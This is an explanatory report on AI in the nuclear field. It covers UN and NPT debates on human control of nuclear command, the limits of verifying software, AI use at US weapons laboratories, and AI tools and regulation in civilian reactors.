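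The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control and put it into effect. The policies should say that systems containing AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Governments should tell relevant international forums about these measures, but only voluntarily and without harming their national security. The Assembly also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps, such as exchanging information, that make rivals less likely to misread each other).

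Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding, as RSIS, a research school in Singapore, points out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Mexico also assured other delegations that the resolution would create no new mechanism or process.

The demand covers more than the earlier promises because it applies to whole command systems, but it is also harder to interpret. The resolution has no definition of control that would settle whether early-warning software may send out alerts automatically, as the US system already does. It is also unclear which states should publish a policy. The Assembly addressed that request to "nuclear-weapon States", which leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea if the term has its NPT meaning.

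The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its 81st session, which opened in September 2026. It remains unclear what the Assembly did about it that autumn.

### Who voted against it, and why

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had voted almost the same way a month earlier, with 115 votes for, 8 against and 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

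According to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate said the day before the committee vote that states should not separate AI in nuclear command from the wider subject of strategic stability, and that the discussion should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The delegate also called the resolution premature because governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so states could interpret any commitment differently.

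The point about definitions is fair. Switzerland voted in favour but made a related criticism, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said the text did not account for what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons, and thought part of the preamble confused general digital risks with weaknesses particular to AI. But a lack of definitions is also a reason to work on them, and the resolution calls for common understandings.

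The United States, the United Kingdom and France said they could not support a text that omitted AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to RSIS. The text mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as better verification. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia also wanted more balance but voted in favour.

Still, the missing benefits seem a weak reason for three governments to oppose a demand so close to their own promise. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-weapon states also wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. That is plausible, because the resolution asks for more than the three governments had offered. It covers whole command systems and urges governments to publish policies on how they keep control. Their votes are therefore not evidence that they want machines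 to launch nuclear weapons.

The US delegation also warned about "centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, but it was explaining its vote against a separate resolution on military AI in general.

China's reasons for abstaining resembled those of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to RSIS. Pakistan argued that the resolution ignored nuclear risks from AI outside command systems, as well as differences in how states run those systems and what they disclose. Egypt supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had made it much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which rejected it anyway.

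### How human control disappeared from the 2026 NPT text

Human control over nuclear weapons came up again at the NPT Review Conference in New York in April and May 2026. These conferences try to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single government can keep a sentence out. The first draft referred to maintaining human control, but that reference was gone by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The revised text still mentioned discussions of the risks and benefits of emerging technologies.

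The UN account does not name an objector, but *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) names Russia. It reports that Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, all endorsed some version of the language, while Russia called it unnecessary. Russia's position does not fit easily with its argument of the previous autumn, because if human control is so well established that a promise is unnecessary, governments presumably have some idea of what it means.

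Sethi and Samudra also blame the nuclear-armed states as a group. They read the episode as a sign that these states want to keep the question of human responsibility open so they can use it as a bargaining chip in future negotiations.

The claim about Russia is specific and consistent with its earlier vote, but it rests on a single published account. The evidence against the five nuclear-weapon states as a group is less direct. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, but it does not mention the language on human control. The US delegate said at the end of the conference that his government had been prepared to accept the fourth revision, which suggests that the United States did not insist on restoring the sentence.

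Most likely, Russia objected and the other four did not try hard to keep the language. That would make the four partly responsible for the result, but it does not show that they were holding the issue back for a future deal. They may have thought the sentence was not worth another dispute.

The deletion had no legal effect because the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document. A dispute over how to refer to Iran's nuclear programme was a major reason for the failure to agree. The next Review Conference is due in 2031.

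### Why inspectors could not settle the question

Arms control inspectors mostly check physical objects. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year and compare the missiles, bombers and warheads it found with the other side's declarations. Satellites helped because missile silos are large and take a long time to build.

Software is much harder to check. A technician can copy a program in seconds, keep it on a computer that inspectors never see and install it after they leave. Inspectors could record a program's hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents, and check on the next visit whether it had changed. A matching hash would show that one copy was the same on both days, but not which program ran in between or whether another computer could also send a launch order.

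To prove human control, a government would have to show that there is no way around the human. The US system has some 250 component systems by one estimate. Suppose one of them contained a hidden automatic function, and inspectors could choose systems at random and would always recognise the function when they saw it. They would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it if they examined 25 systems, and would have to examine 238 for a 95 per cent chance. Real inspectors would do worse, because the owner would choose what to declare and inspectors could not determine everything a learned model could do from its parameters.

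No government is likely to allow an inspection thorough enough to prove human control. Anyone who could trace an order from a president to a missile would also learn where to block or imitate it. The inspection could therefore make the system easier to attack, and make the government more nervous in a crisis and more inclined to launch early.

Even full access to the software would not show what its operators do. An officer might have ten minutes or ten seconds to consider an alert, and might have orders to approve whatever the computer recommends. Outsiders still do not know how much freedom the crew of the Soviet Perimeter system had to decide against a launch. Two former officials said Perimeter had an automatic trigger for use only in a crisis. If so, a peacetime inspector would have found it switched off.

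According to ORF, states without nuclear weapons argue that rivalries get worse because it is hard to verify how much AI their nuclear-armed neighbours use. A government that cannot be sure a rival has no automated system may plan as though the rival has one.

Governments are probably most tempted to break a promise of human control in the steps before the launch decision, where a violation would also be hard to detect. Faster AI-assisted warning or planning could help a country even if nobody else knew about it, whereas a secret automatic launch system would endanger its owner without deterring anyone.

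### What governments could do without inspections

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several measures could help without giving foreign inspectors access to command systems.

**Published doctrine.** Resolution 80/23 urges governments to publish their policies, and a useful policy would contain specific rules. For example, a government could promise that no single AI model would process both of the independent sources needed to confirm an attack, or that officers would be able to see every missile track a filter had rejected. A government could lie about such rules, but publishing them would give its own officers, auditors and legislators a standard to apply, and an officer who saw a violation would recognize it. Vague promises don't provide such a standard,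 because almost any arrangement can be described as human control.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes **fail-safe reviews** as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how well nuclear and related systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021. Because a country reviews its own systems, the reviewers can see secrets that no foreign inspector could.

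The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants all nuclear-armed states to conduct new reviews that account for AI. It argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that AI undermines: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. It warns that the people building advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review team would therefore need both kinds of expertise.

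Such a team could start by listing every place where a learned model affects what commanders see, including ordinary military networks that feed into nuclear command. It could then switch each model off, or give it false data, and see whether the crew noticed and could continue without it. This would not reassure an adversary much, because the country would be checking itself and keeping most of the results secret. But a government benefits from finding its own faults even if its rivals do nothing, so it does not have to wait for an agreement. That makes fail-safe reviews the most practical of these measures. Their main weakness is a lack of independence, because anyone with the necessary clearance is likely to have close ties to the organisations under review.

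**Shared definitions.** The five nuclear-weapon states published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. A similar glossary for AI would have to settle whether "AI" includes rule-based software and whether "control" means approving an action in advance or only being able to stop it. It could also say whether a person who sees only the machine's conclusion is in control. Agreement on these points would answer part of Russia's objection to resolution 80/23. Negotiating the definitions might also reveal, before a crisis, that governments had used the same words to promise different things.

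**Exchanges of practice.** Officers from rival states could compare how they train crews to question a machine's output, how they keep exercise data out of live systems and what they do when two sensors give conflicting readings. They could discuss these methods without revealing codes, communication routes or software. They could also agree on how to contact each other if one side's warning system produced a false alarm. Neither side could be sure that the other followed the practices it described, but each could adopt any that would make its own system safer.

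## How do the nuclear weapons laboratories use AI?

The US nuclear weapons laboratories use machine learning to approximate slow computer simulations, interpret experiments and predict how materials will fail. Since 2025 they have also run a commercial language model on a classified computer. The best published results come from fusion research, where scientists can check a forecast against an experiment soon after making it. There is no comparable public result for a nuclear warhead.

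### Certifying weapons without nuclear tests

The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosive test since 1992, but three laboratories have to judge whether its warheads would still work as they age and engineers replace parts. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts, and Sandia engineers many of the others. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that maintains the stockpile.

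The laboratories use data from past nuclear tests, which show how complete weapons behaved when new, and experiments without nuclear explosions, which show how materials and parts behave today. Scientists check their computer codes against both, then use the codes to calculate what an aged or altered weapon would do. The 1996 test-ban treaty does not mention simulation and does not prohibit this work.

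NNSA's head called simulation "essential for designing and certifying the nuclear stockpile" and asked Congress for $910 million for it (Williams 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). NNSA's fastest computer, El Capitan at Livermore, can perform 1.8 billion billion calculations a second. But a detailed simulation can still be too slow to repeat for every small variation in a material or part, so the laboratories want faster substitutes.

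### How a surrogate model works

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to imitate a slow simulation with a fraction of the computation. Suppose an engineer wants to know how hot a metal plate will get with different combinations of five settings, such as its thickness and the heater's power. The simulation divides the plate into many small cells and calculates the heat flowing between them, moment by moment. Each run takes two hours on one computer, and trying every combination of ten values for each setting would take 100,000 runs.

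1. The engineer runs the simulation 1,000 times, with settings spread across the whole range of interest.
2. A training process fits several neural networks to the results, so that each gives nearly the same temperature as the simulation for the same settings.
3. The engineer queries the networks for all 100,000 combinations, which takes a fraction of a second each.
4. Where the networks disagree with one another, their answers are less certain. The engineer runs the real simulation at 100 of these points, adds the results to the data and trains the networks again.

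| Work | Computer time |
|---|---|
| 1,000 simulations | 2,000 hours |
| Training, including the second round | 5 hours |
| 100,000 queries | a few minutes |
| 100 more simulations to check uncertain answers | 200 hours |
| **Total with a surrogate** | **about 2,205 hours** |
| **Simulating every combination** | **200,000 hours** |

The surrogate takes about one-ninetieth as much computing as the simulation, but nearly all of that computing happens before the first useful query. An engineer who needed fewer than about 1,100 answers would use less computing by running the simulation directly.

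Because each query takes little compute, the engineer can also answer questions that were impractical before. For example, if a factory can't make every plate exactly the same thickness, the engineer can run queries for thousands of slightly different plates and count how many would overheat.

### Why it fails outside its data

Suppose all 1,000 simulations used heaters of up to 1,000 watts. The plate is aluminium and starts at 20°C, and each 100 watts makes it about 60°C hotter, so the hottest plate in the data reaches 620°C. None of the simulations included melting, so for a 1,200-watt heater the networks would probably continue the trend and predict 740°C. But aluminium melts at 660°C and absorbs a lot of heat while melting, so the real plate would start to melt and stay at about 660°C. The networks might still agree with one another, since all of them could continue the same trend.

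Running the slow simulation at 1,200 watts would expose the error only if its programmers had included melting. If they hadn't, the simulation and the surrogate would give the same wrong temperature. Comparing the two tests only how well the surrogate copies the simulation, so checking the simulation itself requires an experiment.

### Forecasting a fusion experiment

Livermore's National Ignition Facility fires 192 laser beams at a tiny target to make hydrogen nuclei fuse. The experiments reach temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion, so they serve weapons work as well as energy research.

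*Scalable Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models* (2019) describes an early surrogate for these experiments. The surrogate reproduced both the numbers and the simulated X-ray images that a fusion code produces. Livermore's scientists later combined hundreds of thousands of simulations with the much smaller set of results from real shots, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. They used transfer learning, which applies what a network has learned on one problem to a related one. From repeated shots of one design, they also learned how much the energy output varied.

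A few days before a shot on 5 December 2022, the team told the laboratory's leaders that the shot had a 50.2 per cent chance of releasing more fusion energy than the lasers delivered. The model's estimate for the previous record design, from August 2021, was 17.3 per cent. The December shot released 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy, the first time any laboratory had passed this threshold.

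Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the forecast as 74 per cent, citing the team's later paper in *Science*. This figure and Livermore's may come from different versions of the model or different definitions of success. Livermore's is the more reliable guide to what the team told its leaders before the shot.

Forecasting the result was a much harder test than explaining it afterwards. But one success can't show that 50 per cent was the right probability. If a rival model had given the shot a 25 per cent chance, the result would favour Livermore's model by only two to one. As Kelli Humbird, a physicist on the team, said, "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." The team planned to test its forecasts on further shots.

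Livermore has since tried to automate more of the process. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (2025) describes language-model agents that set up fusion simulations, run them and analyse the results. This could save scientists a lot of routine work, but they would have to check the agents' choices as well as the physics.

### Materials, inspection and old code

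Los Alamos National Laboratory has trained a large model to predict how materials will fracture and how long they will last, and reports "significant promise" in preliminary results. Such predictions could help engineers decide when to replace an ageing part. Scientists can check the predictions by breaking samples, although a sample aged quickly in a laboratory may not behave like one that has spent 40 years in a warhead.

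The public example of AI inspection involves laser equipment, not weapon parts. Ecoportal's *El Laboratorio Lawrence Livermore incorpora un sistema crítico para los experimentos* (2026) describes a robotic system that uses AI to look for microscopic damage on the National Ignition Facility's optics. For weapons, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* sets a goal of detecting anomalies while a material is being made, which would reduce the testing needed afterwards. Rare defects would be the hardest to learn to detect. If a defect occurs in one part in 10,000, a training set of 1,000 parts has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none.

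Language models could also translate old simulation codes into newer programming languages or adapt them to new kinds of processor. Programmers can check a translation by running both versions on the same inputs, although matching results don't guarantee that the versions will agree on other inputs. The Department of Energy's list includes the goal of using AI agents to work out what old software in national security systems does. The department says experts still do this largely by hand.

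### OpenAI's models on a classified computer

In January 2025 Los Alamos agreed with OpenAI to install OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, and by August the machine was running the o3 model, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Scientists from Livermore and Sandia also use Venado. Because the model runs on the laboratory's own processors, scientists can presumably use it on classified data without sending anything to OpenAI.

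Los Alamos says Venado's uses include studying plutonium ageing and protecting against biological threats. NNSA's acting head at the time said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyse diagnostic data, improve the design of experiments and run its facilities better. Los Alamos says the national laboratories use OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications", but it does not report how much time the models save or how often they are wrong. o3 is now an old model, so the 2025 announcement is a poor guide to what the laboratories can do with AI today.

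The Washington Times (2025) reports that Beck, a nominee for a senior NNSA post, told the Senate that AI was helping to maintain and modernise every current warhead. This description could cover anything from searching documents to designing components.

In addition to OpenAI's work with the laboratories, Los Alamos describes a growing collaboration with the chip company Nvidia, whose processors Venado uses. Los Alamos said in 2025 that it planned another AI machine for basic research. NNSA has also asked industry for ideas on AI, with aims that include "accelerating nuclear weapons development timelines". NNSA's testing of public AI models for nuclear risks is separate work.

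### The weapons part of the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade. By its first anniversary, it had 297 research projects at 369 institutions and $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). These figures cover all fields of science, so they don't show how much of the programme serves nuclear weapons. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), the programme's head, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research money to it.

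Seven of the programme's first 26 "challenges" focused on nuclear weapons and national security, by the count in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Some of these involve detecting foreign weapons programmes or tracing nuclear material. The list has since grown to 33, and at least three of the current challenges concern making weapons:

- designing components and complete systems, both conventional and nuclear;
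- developing, producing and qualifying materials;
- connecting experiments to design, production and the upkeep of the stockpile.

The Department of Energy says the design challenge will cut development "from years to months". AI would turn written requirements into simulations, suggest the most informative experiments, and sort the results so that experts see the most important ones first. The department promises that weapons professionals will stay responsible for the most consequential technical judgments. But experts can't question a strange result that the software ranked too low for them to see, the same problem as with a missile-warning filter that hides doubtful tracks.

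Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, infers in *Project Genesis at LLNL* that most of the laboratory's AI work relates to nuclear weapons, because about 89 per cent of the laboratory's requested 2027 budget does. That is a reasonable guess, but the overall budget doesn't show how the laboratory divides its AI work. A fusion surrogate model can also serve both weapons and energy research.

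The programme's first hardware from the weapons laboratories is Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle. The three laboratories and NNSA's Kansas City plant designed it with AI and supercomputers and made it with 3D printing. In May 2026 they dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over Utah, and both tests succeeded. NNSA (2026) says that development was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than with traditional manufacturing.

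Those are large gains, but the announcement does not identify the project used for comparison or separate the effect of AI from that of 3D printing. In a hypothetical example, a traditional project takes 42 months, printing cuts this to 12, and AI cuts it to six. The project is then seven times faster, but printing accounts for 30 of the 36 months saved. Aires Tide is also a proof of concept, so it did not have to meet the reliability standards for a nuclear weapon.

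### Would new warheads arrive sooner?

AI could plausibly shorten the design stage, since surrogates let designers compare many more options and agents can prepare the simulations. The effect on when a warhead enters service depends on how long the other stages take. For example, a programme might take three years to design a warhead, three to test and qualify it, and six to prepare factories and produce it. If AI cut the design stage to three months, the total would fall only from 12 years to nine and a quarter.

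Manufacturing is a serious constraint in the United States. Williams testified that the production system "lacks both the capability and capacity" to complete its expanded task on time. Some uranium and lithium work still takes place in buildings from the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress wants 80 new plutonium pits (the cores of warheads) a year as close to 2030 as possible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). Williams's nearer target is for Los Alamos to make at least 100 pits in total by the end of 2028. For 2027, NNSA requested $8.8 billion to modernise production, nearly ten times its request for simulation.

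AI might also help in the factories. The Department of Energy calls large metal castings and forgings a key bottleneck, and a good model could predict which settings will produce a flawed casting before anyone pours the metal. But it can't replace a missing building or a trained workforce. NNSA has also sped up some work, apparently by other means. Williams reported that the first B61-13 bomb was finished almost a year early, and his account doesn't mention AI.

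### Can AI make up for the missing tests?

AI could increase confidence in existing weapons. A surrogate model can show how thousands of small differences in materials and parts would affect a calculated result, including combinations that nobody would have had time to simulate. AI could also recover evidence from the laboratories' own records. Scientific American reports that Genesis will search classified test results and old research, some of it in handwritten notes, paper files and photographic film. Herbert Lin, who studies AI in nuclear command at Stanford, told the magazine that there was "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody had found.

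But AI can't add to the number of past explosive tests. A flexible model can often fit a small set of old results in several ways that give different answers for a new design. Scientists could hide some old results from the model and see whether it predicts them. If it gave a 90 per cent confidence range for each of 20 hidden results, about 18 should fall within their ranges. This would not be a fully blind test, because scientists have spent decades adjusting the simulation codes to match the same results, and a surrogate trained on those codes would inherit the adjustments.

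The main difference from the fusion forecasts is that scientists can check those against another complete experiment, whereas they can test only parts of a weapons calculation. A surrogate is therefore most trustworthy for small changes to a design that the United States tested before 1992, and becomes less trustworthy the more a design differs from those in the archive.

AI could therefore weaken or strengthen the case for new nuclear tests. It might help the laboratories show that a replacement part keeps a warhead within the range of past tests, which would make a new test harder to justify. It might also help them produce unfamiliar designs faster than they can gather evidence that the designs work, and a promising design that nobody could certify would give supporters of testing a stronger argument. Members of Congress asked about US testing policy at two hearings on NNSA's 2027 budget.

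## How is AI used in nuclear reactors?

US nuclear power plants use AI every day to search documents, and some use machine learning to plan maintenance and fuel loading. Uses closer to operating the reactor are mostly being tested or have only been proposed. There is no public evidence that a machine-learning model controls a commercial reactor or decides when to shut one down. More is publicly known about AI in civilian plants than in the weapons laboratories because civilian regulators publish much of their work.

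### Searching documents

A plant builds up decades of licences, procedures and repair records, and staff can spend hours looking for one requirement. In November 2024, Diablo Canyon in California announced it was installing Neutron Enterprise, which its supplier, Atomic Canyon, called the first generative AI tool installed at a US nuclear plant (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*). Atomic Canyon began by downloading about 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) (The Markup, 2025).

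The software converts scanned pages to text and finds the passages closest in meaning to a worker's question. A language model then writes an answer from those passages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The worker can check the answer against the original pages.

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched a second tool, NIVA, which searches documents shared across the industry. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried it in a six-month pilot. *IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all 94 US reactors had the chance to adopt AI in 2026 and that most did.

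Diablo Canyon's AI tool was meant to cut search times "from hours to seconds", according to the American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon*. That was a goal set at launch, not a measured result, and it doesn't show how often the tool's answers are wrong.

Several plants also use AI to sort staff reports of problems by seriousness, according to the IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025). A sorting mistake could matter more than a poor search result, because ranking a report too low might delay a repair.

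### Drafting licence applications

A company that wants to build or operate a reactor has to show a regulator that the reactor will be safe. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) describe several projects that use language models to draft the documents for this. Idaho National Laboratory is working with Microsoft, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory with Atomic Canyon. The reactor company Westinghouse has trained a model on its own records. These tools are at an early stage, and Guerra and Khlaaf consider the promised savings of time and money unsubstantiated.

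The NRC also uses AI. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening the agency's licensing reviews. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the reduction was a matter of months. But AI may not explain all of the reduction, because the White House ordered the NRC in 2025 to approve reactors faster.

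Guerra and Khlaaf object that these tools are based on a misunderstanding of what licensing is for. In Britain, for example, a company must write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a plant is acceptably safe. Writing it makes engineers work out what could go wrong and how to control it. A language model could produce a convincing draft that leaves out a hazard or misreads a radiation limit, and later parts of the argument might rest on the mistake. Automation bias would make such errors hard for reviewers to spot. Guerra and Khlaaf expect that a review thorough enough to find them would take longer than writing the document without AI.

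Developers answer that people review what the software writes. Lloyd's Register, a maritime company that uses OpenAI's models to draft permits for nuclear ships, calls the drafts "ready for review and refinement". The NRC also says that its work on language software keeps "expert judgment firmly in the loop".

Human review helps, but how much depends on how many errors remain afterwards. In an invented example, a draft contains ten errors and reviewers catch 90 per cent, leaving one. If AI triples the number of drafts, each with ten errors, and hurried reviewers catch only 70 per cent, three errors remain in each draft, or nine in total. A fair test would compare the errors left after review with and without AI. The regulator provides another check, but if it used a model similar to the applicant's, both could miss the same error.

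Some of Guerra and Khlaaf's evidence is out of date. They cite a test in which language models answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly, but those models date from 2024. A tool that looks up the relevant document also has an easier task than a model answering from memory.

Their point about understanding would hold even if a model wrote a perfect safety case, because engineers who had not worked through the argument might not notice when a later change to the plant undermined it. AI therefore seems better suited to finding references and checking that chapters are consistent than to writing the argument.

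### Predicting equipment faults

Some utilities use monitoring data to service equipment when it shows signs of wear, instead of at fixed intervals. AI software learns the normal patterns of temperature, flow and vibration and flags departures from them. A warning can let staff repair a pump before it forces the plant to shut down.

Researchers have also used neural networks to check the cooling-system sensors of ETRR-2, a research reactor in Egypt. They trained one network per sensor to estimate what that sensor should read. If a thermometer showed 60°C when its network estimated 50°C, the software would treat the thermometer as faulty and send the 50°C estimate to the monitoring system instead.

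This could keep a broken sensor from misleading operators. But if the water really had warmed in a way the training data did not include, the software might replace a correct reading with a wrong but reassuring one. Showing operators both numbers would reduce that risk.

AI tools that look for cracks in ultrasonic scans of welds and reactor vessels have reached field trials. They mark suspicious areas in large volumes of scan data, and an expert decides whether each is a flaw. Someone would also need to check a sample of the unmarked data for missed cracks.

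### Advising operators

Most tools that advise control-room operators are still being tested. The IAEA describes a system designed to detect faults earlier than conventional control-room equipment does. Developers installed it on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's whole control room, and an assessment of crew performance was positive. This is evidence that crews can work with the system, though only for simulated faults.

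The companies Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to simulators that train nuclear plant operators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026). Training is a safer place to start than a working reactor, since a bad suggestion would affect only an exercise.

During a serious fault, hundreds of alarms can sound at once. Software can group them and point the operator to a likely cause. The IAEA says operators must still be able to open the complete list, which lets them find an alarm that the software has put in the wrong group.

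### Optimising fuel loading

When a reactor stops to refuel, staff replace some of the fuel and decide where each bundle, or assembly, should go. A good arrangement produces power for longer without overheating any part of the core. Conventional computer codes predict how an arrangement will behave, but the reactor never matches the prediction exactly.

Developers have trained neural networks on past differences between predictions and measurements in boiling water reactors. The networks correct new predictions, so planners can use less spare fuel and avoid unexpected reductions in power. A related model predicts how much moisture the steam will carry towards the turbine, where moisture can damage parts and expose workers to more radiation. The IAEA reports that planners already use this model to plan fuel reloads.

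Two research results are more striking but less certain. One study used a genetic algorithm, which creates many fuel arrangements, keeps the best and combines them to make new ones. It found arrangements that ran 118 and 179 days longer between refuellings. Those cores also started with more fissile material, the part of the fuel that sustains the chain reaction, so the arrangement alone did not produce the gain. In the other study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning to design fuel assemblies that could last about 5 per cent longer.

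A bad fuel loading plan could cost a plant a lot of money, but engineers have months to check it with conventional computer codes. The core must also stay within the limits in the plant's licence, whichever software proposed the plan.

### Controlling small reactors

Using machine learning to control reactors is still at the research stage. Conventional automatic controllers already adjust power, pressure and water levels by fixed rules. Developers of very small reactors want more automation because some would serve remote places and produce too little electricity to pay for a large crew. Researchers at the University of Michigan have used reinforcement learning to train controllers on a simulated microreactor to follow changes in demand.

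The NRC rates AI autonomy from level 0, which has no AI, to level 4, where a machine makes decisions without human intervention. At levels 1 and 2, AI helps a person decide, as in the control-room trials. At level 3, the machine decides under human supervision. A remote reactor without a crew would need at least level 3, with supervisors watching from elsewhere.

New reactor designs have no operating history, so engineers would have to train an AI controller largely on simulations, and any errors in the simulations could carry over to the controller. Remote supervision also requires a communications link that hackers might attack. NDTV reports that the automation and connectivity of small modular reactors make them more vulnerable to cyberattacks.

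### Why protection systems stay simple

A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. In a typical design, four separate channels measure quantities such as power and pressure and compare them with fixed limits. If any two channels measure a quantity past its limit, the system releases the control rods, which stop the chain reaction. In many reactors the rods drop under gravity, so a power cut also shuts the reactor down.

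Such a system is deterministic, meaning the same readings always produce the same action within a known time. A trained model can be deterministic too, but it is much harder to test fully. Four channels that each vote yes or no can produce only 16 combinations, so engineers can test them all. If a trained model read 50 sensors with ten possible values each, there would be 10⁵⁰ combinations.

Separate channels also protect against individual failures, but a shared flaw removes most of that benefit, as it does with missile-warning sensors. The system fails when at least three of its four channels miss the same dangerous event. If each channel independently misses one event in 1,000, the system fails about four times in a billion events. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures came from a flaw common to all four, such as an error in a shared model, the system would fail about once in 100,000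 events, roughly 2,500 times as often.

Keeping the protection system simple also makes it safer to try AI elsewhere in the plant. If a learned controller made a mistake, an independent protection system could shut the reactor down before it caused an accident. The IAEA therefore advises plants to isolate AI from safety-critical systems. It does not completely rule out using AI for emergency shutdown, since it says in the same report that any such AI should have a manual or automatic backup.

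### What regulators want to know

The IAEA's report suggests that developers ask what could go wrong, how serious a failure would be, and what would protect the plant if the AI failed. They should also tell the regulator:

- whether the model stays fixed after approval or keeps learning;
- how it responds to an ageing sensor or missing data;
- how staff will notice that its performance is getting worse;
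- what training its users will receive.

Giving an AI model a safety role can affect the requirements for other equipment. For example, a sensor previously used only for maintenance might need a higher safety classification if the model came to depend on it. The IAEA suggests running a new system alongside the existing one, at first only to make recommendations, and giving it more authority if it meets agreed targets. For safety-critical uses, it says that being able to explain a model's output usually matters more than a small gain in accuracy.

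The NRC says its existing rules are "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas may need clarification. It reached this conclusion in a 2024 review of its regulations and more than 500 guides, and repeated it on a page updated in November 2026. The difficult areas include rules that assume a person will do a task. For example, according to Nuclear Engineering International, it is unclear whether operators should train only on the controls that people use, or whether an AI system needs a switch for handing control back to operators.

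The NRC has no rules specifically for AI, a gap criticised in Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*. "Unregulated" is too strong, because the NRC's general safety rules apply whatever technology a plant uses. But those rules do not specify how much testing would be enough for a learned model with a safety role, and the NRC is still funding research on how to verify such models.

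The NRC now calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* explains that both terms refer to the same technologies, so the new name does not mean plants have started using more powerful systems.

The IAEA's position is also unfinished. Its 2025 report offers expert advice rather than binding standards, and leaves a full treatment of safety and security to a separate publication. The IAEA's *Technical Meeting on Artificial Intelligence Use in Nuclear Operations*, held in Vienna from 30 November to 4 December 2026, invited talks on autonomous operation and on how to classify and assess AI for safety. In one international exercise, regulators worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

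### Which reactor software matters for proliferation

A tool that finds repair records has little bearing on nuclear weapons. Computer codes that model reactor cores and fuel matter more, because they calculate how the fuel changes during operation, including how much plutonium forms in it. Power companies need these calculations for refuelling, safety and waste management. A government could use the same kind of code to plan plutonium production for weapons.

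A surrogate model trained on such a code would have the same two uses and give answers faster. The IAEA notes that a neural network could already replace the core model in a training simulator. A surrogate could also give people some of a restricted code's abilities without the code, which raises a question about the export rules on reactor technology. The same calculations can help inspectors estimate how much plutonium spent fuel should contain.

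Still, conventional codes have done this work for decades, so AI mainly adds speed. A government seeking plutonium would also need a reactor, fuel and a plant to separate the plutonium. These are all much harder to obtain or hide than software.

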